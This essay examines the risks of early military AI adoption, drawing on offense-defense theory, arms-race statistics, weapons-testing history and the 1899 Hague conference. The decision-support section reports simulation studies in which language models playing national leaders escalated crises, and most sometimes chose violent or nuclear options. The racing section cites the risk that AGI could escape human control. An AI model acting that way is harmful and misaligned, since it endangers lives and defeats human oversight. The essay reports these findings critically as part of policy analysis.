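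An example with software shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has some chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed.

| Attacker's chance of finding a flaw | Defender's chance of finding it | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
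| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 |

In this example, getting a better tool early matters more than whether the tool favors attack. As both sides improve together from 10% to 90%, the attacker gains at first and then loses what it gained. The effect is much larger if only one side improves. The attacker has 81 flaws to use if it gets the better tool first, but only one if the defender does.

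Real defenders have a harder job. After finding a flaw, they must write a repair and get every user to install it, while an attacker may need only one machine that somebody forgot to update. AI can help write repairs faster, but a navy still has to take an old warship out of service to upgrade it. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that in the long run defenders will find every flaw there is to find, but that assumes the program stops changing, and programmers keep adding new code.

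Formal verification could help with the constant supply of new flaws. Engineers prove mathematically that a program cannot fail in a specified way, which rules out a whole class of flaws, including undiscovered ones. AI can help write these proofs. However, the proofs cover only the properties that the engineers chose to prove, and an attacker can still get in with a password that an employee gives away, even if the program has no flaws.

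Fearon describes another effect, which may discourage attacks. A commander who suspects that enemies have already broken into the army's computers can't be confident that any complicated operation will work. Fearon thinks this worry could make war slightly less likely if both sides share it. But if only one state could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications, it could gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

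### Drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

Azerbaijan's and Ukraine's wars are weak evidence about AI. Azerbaijan was much richer than Armenia and might have won without an early start in drones. Remote pilots also flew most of the drones, so the two wars are better evidence about cheap aircraft than about machines that choose their own targets. Ukraine used drones to attack as well as defend. In 2025 it smuggled them deep into Russia and attacked airfields there, which Fearon mentions as proof that weapons can get past a border.

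More autonomy would let armies use many more drones, because each one would no longer need its own pilot. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that swarms may follow the same path as software attacks, favoring attackers first and defenders later, once defenders have enough interceptors to cover every target worth hitting. The theory does not predict when that shift would happen. If it is right, an army that fields swarms before then can gain ground with them, and its rivals have good reason to worry about being late.

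Fearon expects the gains to be limited. The first states to use advanced AI on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold some marginal territory, which he thinks would not be especially new in military history. His most worrying example is Taiwan. If China had better targeting first, it could help China disable American forces early in an attack. The United States could respond by spreading out and moving its missiles, but he concedes that the time this takes could matter.

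### Decision support

Some military AI sorts intelligence, suggests targets or recommends a course of action to a commander. These systems neither attack nor defend, and their promised benefit is speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, spoke in 2015 of operating at "machine speed".

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster adoption is not always better. He describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when people think it works better than it does. Users then trust it too much and stop looking for its mistakes, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the technology has improved but people still doubt it. On this account, both warnings in Paragraph 8 can be right about the same system at different times. An army that adopts the system during the hype period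 suffers from its mistakes, while one that waits through the trust gap lacks a system that works. However, a government can't easily tell which period it is in.

Experiments with language models suggest that an army that rushed to adopt the best AI adviser available in 2024 could have ended up with a reckless one. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which researchers had five models, including GPT-4, play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Far more capable models have since replaced all of these, so we can't infer from these results how often today's models would escalate.

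There is little evidence on whether military AI systems have helped anyone win. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure progress in its effort to link sensors and commanders across the services and allied forces. Until it can do so, the Pentagon will find it hard to show what it has gained by starting early.

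### Threats to nuclear forces

A late adopter would have the most to fear if AI could disarm a nuclear power. In an interview by Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discuss how some theorists think this could happen. AI might disable the networks that control a country's nuclear weapons, locate all the weapons so that an enemy could destroy them at once, or make missile defenses good enough to stop any that are left. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a broader possibility, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system.

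Fearon thinks countermeasures would work. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale, so even a superintelligent adviser couldn't reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could also add decoys cheaply and further isolate its control systems from outside networks. If a cyberattack still disabled those systems, the effect would probably be temporary.

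Fearon is equally doubtful about a perfect missile defense. Missiles can change course at random, and a country facing such a defense could instead smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. He concludes that the first state to build human-level AI would not gain a sudden military advantage large enough to justify panic.

The practical problems that Horowitz describes support the same conclusion. An attacker who finds a mobile launcher can still miss it, because the launcher can drive away while the attacker passes on its location and the missile is in flight. Tracking submarines would take a huge number of underwater sensors, with better batteries as well as better software.

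These arguments apply to countries with well-protected nuclear weapons. They are much less reassuring for a state with no nuclear weapons, or with a few that are easy to find. Horowitz expects governments that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems, and less confident ones to take more. The pressure to adopt AI would then be strongest among the weaker nuclear powers, which probably also have less money for testing.

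Fearon also admits that countermeasures such as smuggled bombs can themselves be dangerous, and that few people would feel safer with them. Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

### The argument for racing

The most ambitious version of the early-adopter claim concerns AI that does not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues describe the argument before criticizing it. A country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, could use it to design even better AI. If AI kept improving rapidly in this way, the leader might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,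 argued that a lead would also make the world safer, because the leader could use some of the extra time for safety work.

Rendall and colleagues answer that if the United States races, it could lose, it could provoke a war, or the AI could escape human control, in which case it would matter little who came first. They doubt Aschenbrenner's plan partly because it depends on a government wanting to use its lead for safety work. Racing discourages this, since AGI is quicker to build without safety work. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

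They also question whether there is a race at all. China does not appear to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public. The United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government that believed it was in a race would be unlikely to do. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

That warning is similar to the fear that Paragraph 8 will create pressure by talking about it. Rendall and colleagues describe a risk but do not show that it has happened. They also have in mind much stronger language than Paragraph 8's, such as President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI "wins".

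### How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

An early lead is worth less if rivals can copy it quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. Theft could shorten leads further. Brundage notes that OpenAI was reportedly hacked in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024.

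Those percentages compare general-purpose AI systems, however, and an army needs more than a good model. Fearon points out that an army with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to get it manufactured and then make thousands of small decisions about how units will use it. Because a spy can quickly steal the code but not a brigade's experience of using it, leads in software may be short while leads in military use last for years. Skipping trials does little to build a lead in military use, since soldiers get some of that experience in trials.

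A short lead can also be dangerous. A state that expects its rival to catch up by next year has reason to use its advantage now, and the rival has reason to fear that it will.

An unreliable system may not bring any lead. Horowitz observes that militaries want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. He also notes that the inventor Robert Fulton offered the British Admiralty a submarine roughly a century before German submarines showed what such a vessel could do, so Britain lost little by waiting.

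Reliability matters more when a failure does more harm. A cheap attack drone that misses four times out of ten may still be worth having if its misses land in empty fields. A warning system that gives one false alarm of a missile attack a year could be worse than none. Paragraph 8 covers both with the phrase "military disadvantage", although the case for adopting quickly is much stronger for the drone.

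Brundage is less confident that militaries will hold back. He predicts that competition will make the disadvantages of delay, and of being more cautious than other states, "intolerable". Even an unreliable system can add to the competitive pressure, because rivals who see the parade or the announcement, but not the test results, may rush to match something that does not work.

### Objections to offense-defense theory

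Many scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful idea. One complaint is that nobody can measure it. The same tank can break through a line or plug a gap in one, and the result of a battle also depends on terrain, training and numbers. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no fixed balance and that geopolitics mostly determines their effects.

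Garfinkel and Dafoe answer that a balance exists only for a particular goal, kind of conflict and set of opponents, so one can ask whether drones help Russia take Ukrainian towns but not whether AI favors attack. Jervis similarly defended the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. He quoted a British foreign secretary of the 1930s who said that practical people could still tell which side of a blurred border most of the land was on. That argument is reasonable for forts and heavy artillery but weaker for software, much of which is hard to classify as offensive or defensive.

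Another objection is that an offensive advantage may be less harmful than Jervis believed. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight long wars. With a very large offensive advantage, wars are likely but shorter and cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe also cite an early paper in which Fearon suggested that easy conquest might make cautious leaders less willing to start a war, because they could lose everything.

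Keir Lieber, a political scientist at Georgetown University, disputed the theory's best historical case. Jervis and others held that leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they wrongly believed that attacking would bring quick victory. Lieber argued that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. If he is right, mistaken belief in a quick victory explains much less about 1914 than the theory's supporters thought.

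Supporters reply that leaders' beliefs about the balance affect their choices even when those beliefs are wrong. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can explain a war by the actual balance or the imagined one, whichever fits. But the pressure to adopt military AI depends on what leaders believe. A general who thinks a rival's AI will be decisive has the same reason to hurry whether or not that belief is correct.

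Official statements can shape such beliefs. Jervis wrote in 1978 that having more nuclear missiles helps a state in bargaining mainly when both sides acknowledge the advantage. If the side with fewer missiles convincingly denied that the difference mattered, the other side would gain little from having more. By that reasoning, when dozens of governments agree that late adopters of AI may be at a disadvantage, they strengthen the bargaining position of whoever is ahead and give the rest another reason to catch up. But Jervis was writing about weapons that both sides hoped never to use, whereas drones used in a war do damage even if the country they hit denies that they matter.

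## What data on past arms races show

Political scientists have tried since the 1970s to count how often arms races end in war. In an early study, *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted curves to each power's military spending to estimate how fast it was changing, and used these estimates to decide which disputes had followed an arms race. Of the 28 that had, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

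### How the count changes with the cases

Other researchers soon challenged both the arms race index and the list of wars. They could not reproduce the index, and the method could score a dispute as an arms race when only one side was arming. Most of the evidence for Wallace's finding also came from the two world wars, which he had split into many separate cases. If three allied powers fight two others, for example, counting each pair of enemies turns one war into six cases. If all five powers were arming beforehand, that war supplies six examples of an arms race that ended in war. Wallace also counted the Soviet Union's clash with Japan in 1945, near the end of World War II, as a separate case.

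In *Arms Races and Escalation*, a reply to Wallace under the same title, Diehl (1983) recoded the major-power disputes of 1816 to 1970. His table has 86 disputes, not many fewer than Wallace's, but only 12 wars instead of 26. Three of the 13 disputes with an arms race ended in war, against nine of the 73 without one. If arms races made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance roughly a third of the time. With so few arms races, a couple of coding decisions could change the result. One fewer war after an arms race would have almost closed the gap, and two more would have made it statistically significant.

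In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by testing each competing measure of arms races on each competing list of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and significant in every combination. Dropping the disputed pairs of enemies from the world wars did not weaken it much. The last row of the table uses Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes between major states.

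| Study | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's data, a dispute was about three times as likely to end in war if both sides had been arming. But about three-quarters of the disputes with an arms race did not end in war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. Sample added that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had coded as harmless were between countries that were at war with each other within five years. That makes arms races look more dangerous, but countries that quarrel without arming may also fight within five years, so the five-year rate of war needs to be compared across both groups.

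The result also depends on which states are arming and when. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) covers all militarized disputes, including those of small states. Mutual buildups made war more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not between a major and a minor state. After the Second World War, this pattern disappeared among major states and changed substantially for the others. Disputes over territory escalated much more often than other disputes in almost all circumstances.

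Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for the change, since they make war between major powers far more destructive. Sample thought that no single theory was enough and that researchers should also consider leaders' psychology and changing ideas about war. The cause is also hard to identify from a few decades dominated by one rivalry. Whatever the cause, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the older record is a poor guide to whether an AI arms race between them would end in war. It may be a better guide for smaller states without nuclear weapons.

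### Rivals who expect war also arm

All the counts so far begin with disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Suppose 100 pairs of states race and another 100 don't. Of the racing pairs, 90 are frightened enough to avoid disputes, while ten have disputes and three of those ten go to war. Of the other pairs, 50 have disputes and five of those 50 go to war. A researcher who looks only at disputes finds war in 30% of those with a race and 10% of those without, and concludes that racing triples the risk of war. But across all the pairs, 3% of those that raced went to war, compared with 5% of those that didn't.

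Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this problem by identifying arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. The rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what we would expect if arms races deterred attacks.

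The possibility that hostility causes both the race and the war is harder to rule out. Suppose arming has no effect on whether states go to war. Twenty pairs of states are so hostile that half of them will fight, and 16 of those pairs arm because they expect war. Another 80 pairs each have only a 5% chance of fighting, and 20 of them arm. On average, nine of the 36 pairs that armed will go to war, or 25%, compared with five of the 64 pairs that didn't, or 8%. These percentages are nearly the same as the ones Sample found, even though refusing to arm would not have prevented any of the wars in this example.

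Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes. They still found a link between arms races and both outcomes. Their model is better evidence than a simple count, but it can only adjust for hostility that researchers can measure, which excludes a general's private expectation that war is near. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), replying to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had asked for tests that could establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious, and for more studies that follow states over time.

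In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks instead whether a buildup was the best way for a state to protect itself. A state with an aggressive neighbor may need to arm and might have fared worse if it had not. In that case, comparing it with a state that has friendly neighbors makes arming look more harmful than it was. Glaser's test makes sense, but it requires judging what would have happened if the state had not armed, which can't be read from a table of disputes.

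Arming could also change how leaders behave once a dispute begins. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, argued that leaders who believe states must rely on force see a dispute differently when both sides are arming. For example, they treat a border incident as a test of strength when they might otherwise leave it to diplomats. If Sample is right, part of the danger comes from shared beliefs about what weapons mean, and a public declaration might affect those beliefs.

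Newer work on military spending is more reassuring, although it studies a different question. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years. They counted a country as in conflict in any year when fighting that involved at least one government killed at least 25 people in battle. They compared each country with itself in other years to remove the effect of permanent features, such as a hostile neighbor. They also controlled for recent conflict.

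Benmelech and Monteiro found that higher military spending had no detectable effect on conflict in the short run. They point out that governments often raise spending because they expect to fight, which should have made spending look more dangerous than it is. A 12% increase, about the size of the average yearly change, was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Since countries were in conflict in about 26% of the years studied, that is a fall of only about half a percentage point.

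But most of their conflicts were civil wars, and they found no discernible effect for wars between states alone. In an analysis of pairs of countries, joint spending had no significant effect on direct fighting. When they also counted cases in which one country backed the other's enemies, joint spending was associated with less conflict ten years later. That analysis had only 61 conflicts. The results also differed by type of government. After a 12% increase in spending, long-run conflict fell by 3.6% in democracies and rose by 0.84% in autocracies. These findings make it harder to claim that every buildup brings war closer, but they do not refute Gibler and colleagues' result about rivals, because a rise in one country's budget is not an arms race.

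### What the arms race data leave out

These studies measure whether arms races precede disputes and wars. None of them records whether governments shortened testing to arm faster, or whether rivals had admitted that they felt pressure to arm, so they cannot show whether Paragraph 8 makes premature deployment more likely.

Spending is also a poor measure of how hastily a military adopts software. Buying more battleships shows up in a navy's budget, but an army can install a targeting program a year early for little extra money, or even save money by skipping the trials.

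### Production before testing ends

Records of weapons programs are more relevant to the question. Militaries in a hurry often start producing a weapon before they have finished testing it, which American officials call concurrency. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, measured concurrency in 14 major American weapons developed in the 1970s. Initial operational testing is done under realistic conditions with weapons like those that troops will use. The study calculated the share of the time planned for this testing that remained when managers approved production. For example, if testing is planned from January through December and managers approve production at the end of March, nine of the twelve months remain, so concurrency is 75%.

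Fear of a rival was one reason the United States overlapped the development and production of weapons. Soviet progress in space during the 1950s led it to speed up its ballistic missile programs, including the Thor, which went from the start of development to deployment in three and a half years. In the 1980s, the government approved production of the B-1B bomber about three years before the end of development testing, because officials wanted to close what they saw as a window of strategic vulnerability. Several years after production began, engineers found serious problems with the bomber's electronics for jamming Soviet radar. Glass notes that a program manager may also want to see the weapon delivered before moving to another job, and a contractor may want the government to commit money to production.

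Glass compared overlap with cost increases and delivery delays. The cost figures exclude increases due to changes in the economy or in the number of weapons ordered. Delay is measured against the time originally planned from the start of full-scale development to the first unit ready for use.

| Share of trials remaining at production approval | Programs | Average unit cost, as a share of the plan | Average delay, as a share of planned time |
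|---|---|---|---|
| 66% or more | 4 | 288% | 50% |
| 33% to 66% | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Below 33% | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Overlap was weakly correlated with cost growth, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so it accounted for about 14% of the variation. With only 14 programs, a correlation that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five. The correlation with delay was only 0.12 in size, and it is negative in the figures Glass lists, which means programs with more overlap were slightly less late.

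Individual programs varied widely. The Copperhead artillery shell and the CH-47 helicopter both had 67% overlap, but the shell cost more than five times its planned price and arrived 41 months late, while the helicopter cost 41% more than planned and had a much shorter delay. The CH-53 helicopter was due to finish all its trials before production, yet its delay was longer than the time originally planned for the whole program.

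These figures probably understate the risk, because all 14 weapons reached the troops. The sample excludes the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, which went into production well before testing was complete. The tests cast doubt on its effectiveness, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985 after buying 146 guns. Managers may also choose overlap for weapons they expect to be easy, which would make overlap look safer than it is. The Pentagon did not draw up a slower alternative for each program, so Glass could not tell how the same weapon would have fared if testing had finished before production began.

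A Pentagon advisory board reviewed 62 programs from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between how much development and production overlapped and whether programs met their goals for cost, schedule or performance. The board recommended more overlap but did not publish detailed data. American policy on overlap has swung back and forth. In 1969, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard concluded that "program after program was in trouble" because production had started before engineers finished development. That July, the new C-5 cargo plane developed cracks in its wings six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second batch, and the wings needed expensive modifications. Packard introduced a policy of "fly before buy". In the mid-1980s he chaired a commission that again recommended testing prototypes first. Congress then barred major programs from going beyond low-rate production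 until initial operational testing was complete.

Completing the planned tests gives little protection if the plan is poor. Glass cites a review by the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, which found incomplete objectives, criteria or plans in 25 of 63 reports on weapons testing. In a separate audit, only 12 of 48 program managers told the office they had used a formal, quantitative measure of risk when preparing their budgets.

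Overlap between trials and production also differs from premature deployment. If a factory makes the first hundred missiles while trials continue, and the army stores them until the trials end, the main risk is expensive repairs. If the army gives them to its troops before the trials end, the troops may discover the defects in battle. Glass's measures of cost and delay are of little use in assessing the risk of such defects, since a weapon can arrive on time and within budget and still not work.

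### The W47 warhead

Glass mentions the Polaris submarine among the programs that others had cited as successes of concurrency. For a time, though, many of the W47 nuclear warheads on its missiles would not have exploded. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) describes what went wrong.

The designers at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted the warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off its conventional explosive at a single point would not cause a nuclear explosion. They had not achieved this when the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958. Unable to test a safer design, they added a mechanical safety device. Other warheads had used such devices successfully, and the designers were fully confident in this one.

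Corrosion later damaged the mechanism. In many of the warheads that inspectors examined, it would not complete the arming operation. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. Engineers could not find a practical repair, so they replaced the warhead's primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of the weapon, with one known to be one-point safe. The laboratory ran a nuclear test to certify the new design.

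Miller and colleagues wrote to defend continued nuclear testing, so they had reason to emphasize problems that came from stopping it. But they worked at the laboratory that designed the W47 and had little to gain by exaggerating its failure. Whether haste caused the failure is less clear. Corrosion takes time, and a longer series of trials on new warheads might have missed it. More testing before deployment could still have helped indirectly, by allowing the designers to develop a warhead that was safe without the device.

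The W52, a warhead built for the Army's Sergeant missile, is clearer evidence of premature deployment. In 1959, two explosions at Los Alamos killed six people and revealed that the warhead's explosive was dangerously easy to set off. Scientists substituted a safer explosive and checked the redesign with calculations and nonnuclear experiments. Nuclear testing resumed in 1961, so they could have tested the new version before it entered the stockpile in April 1962, but they were confident enough not to. When they later tested it, the warhead produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for the Army's purposes. Within three months they had redesigned it and successfully tested the new design.

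A full nuclear test before deployment could prevent this kind of failure. The W80, a later warhead for cruise missiles, had passed extensive nonnuclear tests, including at low temperatures. When it was ready for deployment, Los Alamos ran a nuclear test in the cold, and the primary produced a small fraction of its expected yield. The scientists corrected the design before the warhead entered the stockpile.

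Some critics said many of the stockpile's problems arose because laboratories had not tested the weapons thoroughly. Miller and colleagues replied that no one can test a nuclear weapon under every possible condition. By their count, a third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. Their reply is fair in general, but the W52's designers had omitted an available test that would have exposed the fault.

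The pause applied only to testing, and the United States added seven new warhead designs to its stockpile while it lasted. A government that accepts a limit on testing but keeps fielding new weapons can end up with more undertested systems than before.

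## The Hague, 1899: a lagging power proposes a freeze

In February 1898 Russia's war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, considered the possibility that neither side builds, which Nicholson would leave out of his railway memorandum five years later. Kuropatkin was worried about the quick-firing field gun. An ordinary gun jolted backward when it fired, so its crew had to aim it again. France had secretly developed a 75mm gun whose barrel slid back on a hydraulic brake and returned while the carriage stood still. Early prototypes fired up to 22 rounds a minute (Stevenson, 2018, *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*). Kuropatkin put the rate of Russia's existing guns at one round a minute.

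Kuropatkin told Tsar Nicholas II that quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles, a little under half of its army's annual spending. Russia was already paying for a larger navy and a buildup in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow. He estimated that the guns would cost Austria-Hungary, Russia's rival, 100 million, a larger share of a smaller budget. He therefore proposed that the two empires put off new artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute. If one power introduced such guns, he argued, all the others would have to copy them "feverishly".

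The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, saw that if only two states stopped, they would fall behind the others, and he expected Germany to oppose its Austrian ally making such a deal. He also thought it almost impossible to stop an invention from spreading. Limits on soldiers and budgets looked easier to monitor and might favor Russia, which had the largest standing army. By August, Muraviev had turned a specific offer to one rival into a general appeal to every government with an envoy in St Petersburg.

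### How much the guns mattered

In *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, Best concludes that Tsar Nicholas's motives were mixed. Besides the Austrian guns, he lists the general strain of military spending on a country trying to industrialize. W. T. Stead, a British journalist who campaigned for the conference, credited the tsar's interest in Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate who argued that new weapons had made war ruinous for everyone. Stevenson adds that the Foreign Ministry hoped a display of peaceful intentions would help Russia expand in East Asia.

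The guns best explain why the discussion began when it did, but they don't explain the conference itself. In the summer of 1898 the Russian War Ministry decided to buy quick-firing guns anyway. If the conference began as a way to avoid paying for them, Russia had abandoned that aim long before the delegates met.

Some of the evidence for the artillery motive may also be selective. It includes Kuropatkin's diary and other Russian papers that a Berlin journal published in 1933 and 1934, one of them under a headline calling the conference a comedy. The journal campaigned against the view that Germany had caused the First World War, so it had a reason to pick papers that made Russia look insincere. Still, Kuropatkin had no obvious reason to invent the proposal in his own diary.

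Kuropatkin's fears were partly mistaken. Russian officials believed that Germany already had quick-firers, but its new gun, the FK 96, still jumped when it fired. Austria-Hungary chose to fit a spur to the tail of its old gun and didn't have a reasonably modern field gun until after 1909, so even without a treaty it went without one for about as long as he had wanted.

### A shared burden, and who would gain from a halt

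Muraviev handed the appeal to foreign envoys on August 24, 1898. In the English text in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, he called armaments an intolerable burden on all nations. He said governments were spending millions on weapons that "a single new discovery will to-morrow render valueless", and that if they continued, they would bring about the catastrophe they were arming to prevent. He did not mention that Russia was finding the race harder than its rivals were. He was also asking for less than many newspaper readers supposed. Hawkins (1986) points out in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that the Russians wanted to stop armaments from growing, not to reduce existing forces.

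The proposed freeze would have favored Russia. After Muraviev sent out a detailed program in January 1899, the Russian government's gazette printed a comparison of Europe's armies. Russia had more than a million soldiers in peacetime, while France had 589,000 and Germany 585,000. But Russia spent only about two-thirds as much per soldier as Germany. A freeze on troop numbers would have preserved Russia's lead, and a freeze on new weapons would have kept it from falling further behind in equipment.

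Other governments suspected a trick. Kaiser Wilhelm II thought Russia wanted relief from spending that kept it from matching the other powers, according to Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*. He agreed to take part but said, "I'll keep my dagger at my side during the waltz." The British War Office worried that the other powers would persuade Britain to weaken its navy and then combine against it. British officials defended their own recent rearmament as a precaution against what other states were doing. They described the same pressure as the tsar but used it as a reason to refuse a freeze.

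US Secretary of State Day replied in *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock* that the United States could not reduce its forces while at war with Spain. He added that even its wartime forces were probably far smaller than the main European powers would accept in peacetime.

Russia had not consulted France, its ally. French army chiefs and President Félix Faure feared they would lose the 75mm gun so that Russia could save money, just when the gun might help them win back Alsace-Lorraine from Germany. Kuropatkin had to go to Paris to reassure them.

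The kaiser was largely right about Russia's finances, but that didn't make the offer dishonest. A state losing an arms race gains if everyone stops, but it may also sincerely believe the race is ruinous. Russia could have made its offer more credible by holding back its own new guns, but it was preparing to buy them, and its finance minister told the Germans it could afford to.

### Why the freeze failed

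Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague on May 18, 1899. The Russian program included a broad ban on new firearms but did not name quick-firing field guns, and Russia did not press the subject when it came up. On July 14, while the conference was still in session, France showed its 75mm field gun in public for the first time.

Colonel Gilinsky presented Russia's main proposal, a five-year freeze on military budgets and on the number of peacetime troops in each home country. It left out colonial troops. *The Limitation of Armaments* (Wehberg, 1921) reprints the objections of the German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff. He argued that troop numbers were only one part of a country's strength, which also depended on its railways, forts, reserves and length of service. He added that some territories outside a home country were close enough for their troops to join a European war, and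 that German law already provided for the army to grow until 1902 or 1903.

The railway objection was good, because a state that kept to the freeze could still become more dangerous by moving its troops faster. The objection about German law was in effect that Germany had already decided to expand.

Baron Bildt, the delegate of Sweden and Norway, complained that the freeze would treat modern and outdated armies alike. His own countries were still reorganizing their armies. A freeze would have spared Russia the expense of catching up, but it might have stopped smaller countries that were behind from catching up at all.

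A second Russian draft would have fixed naval budgets for three years and required governments to publish the total tonnage they planned to build. States could fix their budgets somewhat above current spending, and Russia intended to add about 10% to its own. The British, French and American delegates answered that governments could not make promises about budgets their parliaments had not yet approved. Wehberg reports that by 1911 several leading jurists were calling the reasons for rejecting the draft false. *Great Britain and naval arms control* (Keefer 2011) also argues that the law was no obstacle, since warships took years to build and naval attachés could inspect them.

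Russia's proposed limits on rifles, including a maximum of 25 shots a minute, also failed. The delegates resolved that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable" and asked governments to study the possibility. Germany took much of the blame because its delegates opposed limits openly. According to Stevenson, the Austro-Hungarian, British, American and French delegates privately agreed with the Germans.

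### The three declarations

The conference did pass three declarations restricting particular weapons. One was a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed Britain from 1915. These attacks did not break the 1899 ban, which had already expired.

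In another declaration, states agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Best notes that the gases known in 1899 were fairly harmless compared with those that chemists soon discovered. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it toward the French lines. Because the troops had fired no projectiles, Germany could claim to have kept to the declaration's wording. Both sides later fired huge numbers of gas shells, which that excuse did not cover.

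The remaining declaration banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, such as the British "dum-dum". The conference adopted it over British and American objections. Both delegations thought it unfair that the chair had put the main text to a vote before their amendment. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, but the United States never joined the declaration. Armies accused one another of using such bullets in 1914, but their standard rifle ammunition kept its hard jacket.

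The bullet ban lasted best, probably because armies gave up little by obeying it. They already had ordinary bullets that worked, whereas in 1915 German commanders hoped that gas would help them break through the trenches.

### What the armies bought next

Every major army eventually adopted quick-firers. The table follows Stevenson's account.

| Army | First step | When quick-firers were in service |
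|---|---|---|
| France | Began mass production of the 75mm in 1897–98 | By about 1900 |
| Britain | Waited, then chose a quick-firer after the Boer War | 1906, for infantry divisions at home |
| Germany | Bought the FK 96, which was not a quick-firer | End of 1908 |
| Austria-Hungary | Added a spur to its old gun | After 1909, in small numbers |
| Russia | Rushed out its first quick-firer in 1900 | Rearmament finished after 1911 |
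| Italy | Bought a Krupp gun that was not a quick-firer | Barely complete in 1915 |

Germany and Italy suffered for buying new guns too early. Germany spent 140 million marks on the FK 96, and the French held back their 75mm until the Germans were committed. The 75mm made the FK 96 obsolete, along with the gun for which Italy had set aside 60 million lire. Britain had considered re-equipping before the Boer War and might have made the same mistake, but it waited and got a gun that fired up to twenty rounds a minute.

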